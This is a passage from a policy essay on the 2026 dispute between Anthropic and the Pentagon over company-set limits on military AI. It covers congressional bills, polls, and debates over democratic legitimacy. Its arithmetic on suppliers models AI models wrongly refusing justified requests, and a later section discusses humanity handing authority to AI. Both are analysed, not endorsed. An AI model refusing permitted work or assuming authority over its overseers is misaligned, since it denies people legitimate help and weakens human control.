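Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with some corporate funding, argues in Tech Policy Press that limits settled between a cabinet secretary and a chief executive depend on who has more leverage, and that contract pressure can later remove them. He wants the limits "in statute and doctrine". A statute binds every later defence secretary, whichever supplier the Pentagon uses, and members of both parties can debate it in public before it passes. But Congress is slow, and its members know less about AI than the people arguing over it. They can write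 a general rule and leave the technical standards to the Pentagon, but a vague rule would let the Pentagon decide almost everything.

### Directive 3000.09 and the reports Congress asked for

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is still the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," but a person does not have to approve each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. An officer who switched on an approved system against a drone swarm could therefore let it choose its own targets.

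Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before its first use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

Congress has never put the directive's standard into law, but it has monitored the directive closely through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its annual defence policy bill. As Basumallik and colleagues describe, the act for fiscal year 2024 required the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act required yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act added a requirement that the Pentagon notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving the review and give its reasons in unclassified form.

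These provisions give Congress information but no say in the decision, and Congress can be briefed on a change after it has been made. This may soon matter because President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive on 5 June 2026, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Pentagon officials at a hearing that they had "really no guidelines" on AI and "really no law", and that both parties in Congress were to blame (Newswav). In March she introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

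Slotkin's third prohibition would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis, regardless of the origin ...". This includes data bought from brokers, so an intelligence agency within the Pentagon could no longer trace a whole city's phones from purchased records, though an agency outside the Pentagon, such as the FBI, still could.

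On weapons, Slotkin's bill is looser than Anthropic's limit because it borrows the directive's wording. But it refers to the directive by its 2023 date, so the Pentagon could not escape the rule by issuing a new version. The defence secretary could waive the prohibition for up to a year at a time if he certified to Congress that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the system went wrong no more often than trained human operators doing the same job. This would turn Amodei's worry about reliability into a legal test, for which the Pentagon would supply the evidence. The bill allows no waiver for surveillance or nuclear weapons.

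Several more bills followed in June, all from Democrats. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, and Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia on another. Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island wrote the one that went furthest.

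| Sponsors | Main rule | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Three prohibitions, with a waiver for weapons | She expected the Senate committee to adopt it; the committee's text has similar prohibitions |
| Gillibrand | Senior approval for high-risk uses, and normally 15 days' notice to Congress before the first deployment | No cosponsors when announced; she planned to offer parts as amendments |
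| Schiff | A named commander answers for each attack or type of attack, however much AI contributed | Referred to committee |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | The Senate committee adopted large parts |
| Coons and Reed | Human judgement, testing, records and a way to stop the weapon | Basis of the Senate committee's text |

Some of these rules cover uses that Anthropic's two limits did not. Gillibrand's bill covers AI that recommends targets to a person, and it would require logs good enough to investigate a strike like the one in Minab. If a drone lost contact because an enemy jammed its radio link, Schiff's bill would let it attack only targets that a person had already selected.

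On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill for 2027, which largely follows Coons and Reed. Liang writes that it would put the directive's review process into law and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how the weapon selected targets. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang notes that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

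The committee only partly sided with Anthropic. It largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that legislation of this kind will "prohibit" military AI. That criticism is fair for weapons, because a weapon could still choose its own targets if officials thought the human judgement behind it appropriate. Enforcement may also be weak. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these systems, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

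The Republican-controlled committee accepted this language into the bill's main text. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that a controversial proposal would not have got that far. The House was more cautious. Its committee's version directed the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but with fewer specific requirements. The committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported, and the full House passed its version on 22 July.

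The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, and the House released its own version the same day. The two versions still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text and send it to Trump, and negotiators can change or drop any of the June provisions before then.

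Retaliation against suppliers got much less attention. Slotkin's bill does not mention it. The Senate committee's June bill, *Senate Bill 4784*, has a section called "Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk", but the only section with "retaliation" in its title protects tenants of military housing. Congress could help suppliers by settling whether an openly negotiated contract term can count as a supply chain risk, the question that divided Judge Henderson from her colleagues.

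### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. They will then chair the committees and choose which bills get hearings, and they will be able to subpoena officials. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

The separate bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The annual defence bill is therefore the best place for limits he dislikes, because he would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. The outgoing Congress is negotiating the bill for 2027, so Democrats will first control the drafting of the one for 2028.

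Voters gave no clear instruction about military AI in the election. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

### Rules the executive made alone

In the meantime the executive branch makes most of the rules. A later defence secretary could withdraw Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" with a memo, or rewrite Directive 3000.09 and brief Congress afterwards. The next president can revoke Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which told officials to find ways to bring in the most advanced models quickly "from multiple vendors". If the Pentagon does end up with several suppliers, one company's refusal will not delay it for long.

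The administration has also proposed contract language for civilian agencies that would require suppliers to allow any lawful use. If this becomes a regulation, a later administration could replace it without a vote in Congress, but would normally have to publish the replacement and invite comments. Contracts already signed would keep their terms until the parties changed them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps concern how companies manage their own risks and do not limit what the military does with their products. A later president could drop the accord, or a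 company could leave it, without a vote. Under the accord, the White House counts Anthropic among its partners on AI safety even though the Pentagon excludes the company as a security risk.

Rules of this kind come from an elected president and can keep up with the technology, but they restrain officials only as long as those officials want to be restrained. The Pentagon cannot cancel the reports on autonomous weapons, however, because Congress required them by law.

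### What the polls asked

In an Economist/YouGov poll of 6–9 March 2026, 44% of Americans surveyed thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them any way it wants (YouGov, 2026). Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. YouGov's article does not give the sample size.

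Other polls used different wording. Morning Consult surveyed adults for ITIF, Castro's think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The polling firm Change Research asked registered voters about the dispute itself for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

| Poll | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|
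| YouGov, 6–9 March | May companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI any way it wants? | 44% to 25% for companies |
| ITIF, 25 February, 1,976 adults | Do companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees? | 67% yes |
| ITIF, same poll | May companies exclude uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% to 29% for companies |
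| ITIF, same poll | Is penalising Anthropic overreach, or necessary for national security? | 47% to 29% for overreach |
| ITIF, same poll | Should the government use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply? | 45% opposed, 35% in favour |
| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | Nearly half for Anthropic |

More people sided with the companies in every case, but the size of the lead depended on the question. Support was highest, including 65% of Republicans, when ITIF asked only about a company's responsibility. It fell when people had to weigh companies' limits against the military's access. Even then, ITIF (2026) found that 43% of Republicans would let companies exclude uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, compared with the 24% who supported restrictions in general in YouGov's poll. People seem more willing to accept these specific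 limits than a general power for companies to restrict the armed forces.

YouGov's second option also overstates what the Pentagon wanted. Hegseth demanded "any lawful use", which is narrower than any use the military wants, and including the word "lawful" in the question might have won him some support. ITIF's poll took place the day before Amodei publicly refused and two days before Hegseth announced the blacklisting, so people were judging a penalty that the government had only threatened.

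Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group led by Brad Carson, reported that three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. That result is at least as consistent with support for a law passed by Congress as with support for a contract term. YouGov's question didn't offer Congress as an answer, so people who wanted legislators to set the limits had to pick a company or the military, or give no preference.

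### Does a poll make a limit democratic?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used the YouGov result to answer the charge that Anthropic had acted undemocratically. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) asked, "Is it really so democratic to deny the people what they want?" The poll does help Anthropic, because Hegseth claimed to speak for the American people against "unelected tech executives", and on this question more Americans disagreed with him than agreed.

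But 44% is short of a majority, and even a majority in a poll would not be a democratic decision. On Christiano's account, a decision binds people because each had an equal say in making it, and a survey of 2,000 people gives everyone else no say. Respondents also don't have to reconcile their views with a budget or a war plan, and they can't be held to account for the result. If polls could authorise a company's limits, Anthropic would have to drop its limits as soon as opinion turned against them, which nobody in the dispute proposes.

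The split between the parties is another reason to be cautious about the polls. In March, the question of who should control military AI was also a question about Trump and Hegseth. Some Democrats who trusted companies then might trust the Pentagon more under a president of their own party, and some Republicans might shift the other way. Polls are better used as evidence for legislators, who can turn a widely shared view into a rule that outlasts the officials people had in mind when they answered.

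### What the silence of Congress permits

In February, Michael complained that Anthropic had added rules beyond those Congress had passed. His complaint assumes that the executive may do what Congress has not prohibited. This view has some support from the Supreme Court. In 1952, the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, but Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that Congress's inaction may "enable, if not invite" the president to act on his own.

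In his argument about outdated law, Amodei treats the same silence as a gap. On this view, legislators have not necessarily approved of a practice just because it is legal, and a supplier may decline to help with it until they decide.

The first view is stronger on autonomous weapons. Congress asked for reports on Directive 3000.09 three years in a row and left the standard to the Pentagon, apparently by choice. The Senate committee's text would confirm much of that choice, because it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to approve each attack. If it becomes law, Anthropic could no longer say that Congress had overlooked the subject, though it could still argue that Claude is not reliable enough for the job.

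The gap is more plausible on domestic surveillance, because Congress has not voted on letting AI analyse the data of a whole population. Its failure to ban purchases of personal data is weak evidence of approval, because a committee chair can keep a popular bill from reaching a vote and a president can veto one that passes. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon called mass surveillance of Americans illegal in a statement that Newswav quotes, so it can hardly argue that Congress meant to allow it.

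But if a gap in the law gives the executive no mandate for a surveillance programme, it also gives Anthropic no mandate to prohibit one. Like any seller, the company is only free to decline, and the government remains free to use another product. If a company bases a limit on the law being outdated, it should drop that limit once Congress updates the law, even if Congress votes to permit what the company refused. A company that would keep its limit after such a vote is relying on its own values or its doubts about the product, and it should say so before the vote.

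## The argument that company limits are undemocratic, and the replies

Emil Michael called Anthropic's limits "not democratic" but left most of the argument for that charge unstated. It has four premises:

1. Decisions about force and surveillance bind everyone in the country.
2. Decisions that bind everyone should belong to people who answer to everyone.
3. A company that sets a use limit makes part of those decisions.
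4. A company's leaders do not answer to everyone.

If all four are true, a company should not limit uses that the law allows.

Wiblin, who rejects the argument, thinks its strongest version came from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril. Luckey told the New York Post that a defence company that is more selective about its customers than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He lets the US government decide whom he may sell to, and he thinks other companies should do the same whoever is president.

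### Decisions that bind everyone

The claim that decisions about force bind everyone is hard to dispute. People who opposed a war still fund it through their taxes and can be harmed if the enemy retaliates. Musk's reported order to cut Starlink around Kherson illustrates Luckey's worry. If Reuters' sources are right, Musk made a military decision for a country at war, and voters in Ukraine and the United States had no way to remove him for it.

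The people a decision hurts most may have no vote, like the families in Minab or the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored. Deferring to the elected government does little to protect them, because neither the government nor its supplier is accountable to them.

The second premise, that such decisions should belong to people who answer to everyone, is attractive, but elections make officials answerable only for what voters know they did. President Bush won re-election in November 2004, three years after the warrantless wiretapping began, but the public didn't learn of it until December 2005, so nobody could vote for or against it. Until then, the only effective check came from other officials who knew about the programme, such as James Comey and Robert Mueller. This weakens the case for deferring to the president on secret work, but it doesn't strengthen the phone companies' claim to decide,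 because their executives were no more answerable than Bush and knew less.

Some use limits also help keep officials accountable. Luckey said the Pentagon had made sure that the chain of command, not a company, is responsible for the use of force, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*. But Anthropic's limit on weapons gave the company no part in choosing targets. It required a human to decide on each attack, and that person would have been in the same chain of command. Luckey could fairly reply that officials should also decide how much to delegate to a machine. The dispute would then be about who may require human control, since both sides want the military to be responsible for its attacks.

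### Who interprets a limit

Luckey's most original argument supports the third premise, that a company that sets a use limit makes part of the government's decision. Even a limit that hardly anyone would oppose, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and Luckey argues that whoever decides this is making policy. He raised the same problem for autonomous weapons in a post that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes. If a company allowed such weapons for defence only, somebody would have to decide whether defence includes protecting ships during an attack, or stationing a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers this a threat.

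Suppose officers want to strike a lorry whose driver brings fuel to an enemy unit. Lawyers can disagree about whether the driver still has a civilian's protection. If the AI company's contract with the military bans targeting civilians, and the company's interpretation prevails, then a company has decided who may be attacked in a war.

However, the arrangement determines whose interpretation of the limits prevails. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so officials applied the company's two limits themselves, and Anthropic could have objected to a use only if it found out. Luckey's objection is stronger against OpenAI's filters, which apply the company's interpretation before an officer gets an answer, and against any arrangement in which officials must telephone the supplier for an exception.

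Officials have to interpret the word "lawful" too, and John Yoo's secret opinions show how badly they can do it. Luckey replies that Americans can "elect and unelect the authorities making these decisions". Voters have no such power over Amodei, which is a good reason to let the government's interpretation prevail when it disagrees with the company's. It is a weaker reason to have no company limits, since officials who interpret a limit themselves must still find a defensible reading of it.

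Luckey also worries about the combined effect of many suppliers' rules. He told Axios that planners would have to ask whether an operation complied with "these five different companies' versions" of their limits. But in the same interview he said that somebody could probably have got "something equivalent to those policies" by approaching the Pentagon more tactfully. If the Pentagon would have accepted equivalent limits from a more agreeable supplier, they can't be as incompatible with democracy as he suggests.

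### Whom Anthropic answers to

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applies the fourth premise to Amodei. He writes that Anthropic wants Amodei to decide what its models may do, though Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public". Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing shows to whom its leaders are accountable.

The public will be able to buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1% on almost all shareholder decisions. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually not affect the result. If most of the founders can't agree on how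 to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, chooses most of the board. It does so through another single share, which has no expiry date. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. Its members are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

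| Who | What they control | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of most shareholder votes | Nobody |
| The trustees | A majority of the board | The other trustees |
| Public shareholders | 49.9% of most shareholder votes | Anyone may buy shares |
| Employees | A vote on some disputed board appointments | Anthropic hires them |
| American voters | Nothing inside the company | – |

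The trustees fill their own vacancies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The one small check on them is that a board committee can reject their choice for one of the four directors they nominate and put the matter to a vote of the company's employees.

This structure leaves outside investors with little power, but Anthropic wouldn't answer to the public under an ordinary share structure either. With one vote per share, a pension fund can have millions of votes while a citizen who owns no shares has none. Anthropic's structure also isn't unusual for its industry, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

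The structure also weakens one reason for distrusting a company's refusal and strengthens another. People who suspect that a refusal is good for business have less to fear from a board that can put the company's mission ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit company, so the law lets its directors weigh AI safety against investors' returns. But the structure adds to the concern of people who ask what right Anthropic has to refuse, because even its investors could not make it change course, and the board could act on a mistaken principle for a long time.

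The fourth premise is therefore true. Anthropic answers to courts, customers and employees, but none of them represents the public. The argument also depends on the third premise, and the best replies focus on it.

### Deciding what the government does and deciding what one does oneself

Wiblin argues that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two different things. One is that the public should choose its leaders and those leaders should decide on national security, which Wiblin accepts that democracy requires. The other is that private people must supply their labour and products for any purpose the government names, on the government's terms, or face destruction. Wiblin argues that democracy does not require this. On this view, a company that declines to help with a surveillance programme decides only what the company itself will do, and the government can still run the programme.

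Google's exit from Project Maven fits this description well. Luckey told the New York Post that the withdrawal pointed to a world in which Silicon Valley executives had "more foreign policy power than the president". But Google's executives had decided very little beyond what Google would sell, since other contractors took over, the project grew, and American forces used it in two wars.

Wiblin goes further and counts the freedom to decline as part of democracy, citing China and North Korea as states whose offers people cannot refuse. Thompson agrees with much of this. In an interview with TBPN, a live technology talk show, he said that the ability to say no is as American as the duty to support the military, and that he supported Amodei's claim that a private company may choose what to sell.

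Democracies make exceptions to this freedom. They conscript soldiers and compel witnesses to testify, and a court made Yahoo carry out surveillance that the company thought unconstitutional. These cases differ from North Korea because a legislature passed a law, the law applied to everyone in the same position, and people could challenge it in court. Freedom to decline is therefore the default in a democracy, but elected legislators may restrict it openly. Hegseth instead tried to make one company comply by threatening to blacklist it.

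A company's claim to the freedom to refuse is also weaker than a person's. An engineer who refuses to work on a weapon withholds her own labour, whereas Amodei withholds the work of a whole company, including staff who may disagree with him. He is still free to turn down a contract, as any seller is, but his refusal doesn't carry the full moral weight of an individual's refusal on grounds of conscience.

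Wiblin concedes to Luckey that the trouble of working around a supplier's moral objections may be a reasonable ground for ending the contract and switching to an easier supplier. He also suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits as a guard against "a less scrupulous secretary of defence down the road". If a secretary signs such a contract, an elected government has agreed to the limits, which is a good answer to the charge that the company usurped the government's decision. That answer would not persuade a successor who wants to use the tool in a way that an earlier administration promised not to.

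The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has complained that everyone who used to want government control of AI now opposes it. Wiblin replies that someone can support a law letting a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief demands bribes from people who want to pass. The comparison answers the charge of hypocrisy, but a chief who takes bribes is breaking the law, and the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. Wiblin's zoning example is closer. Someone can think that cities should control zoning and still think that the mayor is wrong to block all new housing. Wiblin says that people must then weigh the right process against the right outcome, and can reasonably disagree about which should win. That is sensible, but Luckey would say that it doesn't settle who gets to do the weighing when the subject is war.

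### How many suppliers would have to refuse

Wiblin's distinction works only if the government can turn to another supplier. Suppose that five suppliers offer models that can do the same job, and that each wrongly refuses one justified request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five would refuse the same justified request, leaving the government without help, once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵), compared with once in ten if there were only one supplier.

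The figures are invented, but the same method shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Arrangement | How often wrong refusals block the request |
|---|---|
| Five interchangeable suppliers with independent mistakes | 0.001% |
| Five interchangeable suppliers, half of whose mistakes come from a rule they share | About 5% |
| Five interchangeable suppliers, all of whose mistakes come from a shared rule | 10% |
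| One supplier | 10% |
| Five suppliers with independent mistakes, each doing a different part of the job | About 41% |

Shared rules do the most to raise the chance that all five companies wrongly refuse at once. If half of each company's wrong refusals come from a red line that all five have adopted, they will all refuse together in about one case in twenty, which is 5,000 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. If every mistake comes from the shared rule, five suppliers are no better than one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals are unlikely to be independent, since Altman told his staff in February 2026 that OpenAI would keep the same limits as Anthropic. The two companies also hire from the same pool of researchers, and Thompson thinks most people in the industry side with Anthropic.

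The last row of the table shows Luckey's patchwork. If an operation uses one company's model to read images, another's to translate and a third's to plan routes, any of the three companies can hold it up by refusing. With five such suppliers, the chance that none refuses is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. Adding suppliers reduces the government's risk if each can replace the others, but increases it if the government needs them all.

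The Pentagon moved quickly from one row of the table to another in 2026. Until early that year, Claude was the only AI model cleared for classified settings. After the raid on Venezuela, Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused during the next raid, and he said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" about their dependence on it (Fortune, 2026). By March he was confident of replacing Claude within the six months that Trump had allowed. He said the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models and planned to add Gemini next (*Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, Breaking Defense, 2026). In May, after deals with eight companies, he said the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded" on one model (GovExec, 2026).

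The eight companies cannot necessarily replace one another. The website Live in the Future names them as Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI, SpaceX and Oracle. Nvidia is best known for chips, and Oracle mainly provides software and cloud computing. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, expects some models to specialise in jobs such as writing code, managing supplies or targeting. Such models would be harder to substitute for one another. But Waldron also said that defence officials want connected cloud systems so that they can change models when they need to, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

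A substitute also has to be ready in time, since a second supplier that takes three months to install can't help an officer who has two minutes. The Pentagon kept using Claude within Anthropic's terms after the blacklisting, and Michael said he would extend the deadline if a sensitive operation depended on it. Evidently the Pentagon could tolerate the limits temporarily during a war, even though Michael had called them undemocratic.

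Officials can avoid most of the danger without forcing anyone to sell if they approve several models and keep them ready to use. This works less well if one developer gets far ahead of the rest, because officials could then only replace its model with a worse one.

The same arithmetic limits what a company can achieve by refusing. Suppose a surveillance programme is abusive and each of the five suppliers has a 90% chance of refusing it. There is still a 41% chance that at least one accepts, and the government needs only one. Having many suppliers therefore protects the country much less against an abusive programme than against one company's bad judgement.

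### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson agrees with Luckey about democracy but calls his own point "much more basic and brutal". He takes literally Amodei's January 2026 comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he argues, the government would have every reason to destroy it. To the extent that AI is becoming that powerful, he says, Anthropic is building "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military". In Stratechery he gives the United States two options. Anthropic can accept a subservient position and leave decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government can destroy the company or remove Amodei.

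Thompson told TBPN that the question comes up for AI but did not for nuclear weapons because those began as a government programme. AI is so expensive to develop that only companies selling to everyone can pay for it, so the government is one customer among many. He compared this to Intel's early years, when co-founder Bob Noyce sold chips to the government but refused to design them for it because he wanted the largest possible market. The most powerful new technology therefore starts out privately owned, and the state has to bargain for it.

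Wiblin accepts that Thompson may be right about how powerful governments behave, but objects that he slides from predicting this behaviour to telling people to accept it. Thompson has since denied meaning to do so, telling TBPN that the essay was "not a normative article" and that he should have included that caveat. By "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to people with power, not to himself.

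His denial is believable, but the essay does mix the two. Thompson writes that "might still makes right", that he would rather not trust Amodei with humanity's future, and that the people with guns won't tolerate it anyway. A reader could easily take the last point as support for the one before it. Nilay Patel read the essay as a case for fascism, while Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations and added that Congress was missing from the affair.

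The argument from power also does not depend on elections. A dictatorship would be just as unwilling to tolerate a private rival, and probably quicker to crush it. If Thompson is right, an AI company has a prudent reason to give way under either kind of government, but giving way out of prudence is different from recognising that an elected government has the right to decide.

Wiblin doubts that fear of a rival power explains what the Pentagon did. He argues that a government with that fear would have dealt with the whole industry, tightened security against theft and asked Congress for new powers. In March the Pentagon had singled out one company over contract terms. In September the White House reached an agreement with several developers that came closer to what Wiblin described, but it was voluntary and came seven months after the blacklisting.

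Neither of Thompson's options has happened so far. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost its place at the Pentagon, but it survives and Amodei still runs it. On 29 September he stood outside the West Wing with other AI executives while Trump spoke to reporters. Thompson could answer that his prediction was about much stronger AI, since he wrote that the models of early 2026 were obviously not yet a match for the armed forces. The prediction matters more as models improve, and it gives citizens a reason to want rules in place before a government and a company test each other's strength.

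Thompson wants Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass a surveillance law. He shares Amodei's worry about purchased data but thinks Anthropic's case on weapons is weaker, because a country either trusts its military with such decisions or does not. He admits that his advice would leave "massive loopholes" open to the NSA until Congress acts. He accepts this because, if legality is not the standard, a private executive would have to decide. One social media user told him that Amodei would be a better choice than whoever "comes out of our screwed up democratic process". Thompson disagreed but gave the user credit for honesty.

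### Rules that nobody voted on

Thompson's dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that neither Amodei nor Hegseth should have the last word. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes the case against the company. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. The paper objects that Anthropic's authority is "not derived from democratic institutions or public accountability" and that the company addresses itself to "humanity", which is not a political community that could approve or reject the rules. Good principles and an open process would not fix this, because the public still couldn't change the rules.

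In 2023, Anthropic had members of the public write principles for a model, and about half of their principles differed from the company's own. The experiment suggests that a company can't assume the public shares its values. Anthropic still chose whether to use the results. The constitution it published in January 2026 does not govern the models it supplied to the military.

Much the same complaint applies to Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy, on which Congress never voted. Hegseth has a better claim to decide than Amodei, because an elected president appointed him and can dismiss him. But Luckey's reason for preferring elected officials to executives is also a reason to prefer a law that Congress has debated to one secretary's order.

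### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the big AI companies argued publicly about the second premise. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

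Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Newsweek's Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its story. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products.

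Amodei's reply commits him to most of what Luckey believes. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency, a company can't claim the final say on military questions just because its engineers would decide better. So he has to rely on Wiblin's reply that Anthropic decides only what Anthropic itself does.

His distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply to weapons. A system that finds and attacks a target completes a task, but it also decides whether to use force, and Luckey and Amodei both say that decision should belong to people who answer to the public. Amodei told CBS in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. He would presumably want elected officials to authorise the weapon and set its limits, as Luckey does.

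But if the Pentagon lets a model make decisions, the company that trained it will have shaped those decisions even if the contract contains no use limits. Officials can read a contract and reject terms they dislike, but they can't read a model's training in the same way, and they may not discover how it weighs a civilian's life against a soldier's until it has chosen a target.

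## When refusing is justified

Wiblin's reply to Luckey shows that a company may usually decline to help a government, but it doesn't show when a company should decline. People have proposed at least five grounds for refusing, from narrowest to widest: a manifestly unlawful order, an order the company believes is unconstitutional, an attack on elections or other checks on power, a use the technology cannot perform reliably, and a lawful use that is gravely wrong. To refuse on the wider grounds, a company has to rely more on its own judgement and less on rules the public already accepts.

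### Rawls on disobedience in a democracy

The American philosopher John Rawls asked when citizens of a nearly just democracy may break a law that a legitimate majority has made. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), excerpted in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he distinguished civil disobedience from conscientious refusal. Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy by appealing to the majority's sense of justice. Conscientious refusal is disobeying an order one has been given, perhaps with no hope of persuading anyone.

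Rawls set three conditions for civil disobedience. The injustice should be substantial and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. The dissenters should already have tried ordinary political appeals in good faith. They may also have to hold back if many other groups have an equally good case, because the constitution might not survive if all of them broke the law at once. Rawls left most disputes over economic policy to ordinary politics, because people can reasonably disagree about the evidence and self-interest easily distorts their judgement.

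A company that turns down a contract breaks no law, so it doesn't have to meet these conditions. The reasons behind them still matter, because an important supplier's refusal can obstruct a policy as effectively as a mass protest. A clear wrong is a better ground for refusing than a disputed forecast of how a war will go. A company that claims a right to refuse must grant the same right to every supplier with an equally sincere objection, which leads to Luckey's patchwork. Rawls wanted dissenting groups to agree to limit the total amount of disobedience. That remedy could backfire with suppliers, because they might all agree to refuse.

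Rawls was also writing about people, not companies. He thought people who break the law openly and accept the punishment show that they are sincere. A company's refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity because the company risks revenue rather than prison and may gain other customers, as Anthropic did.

### A manifestly unlawful order

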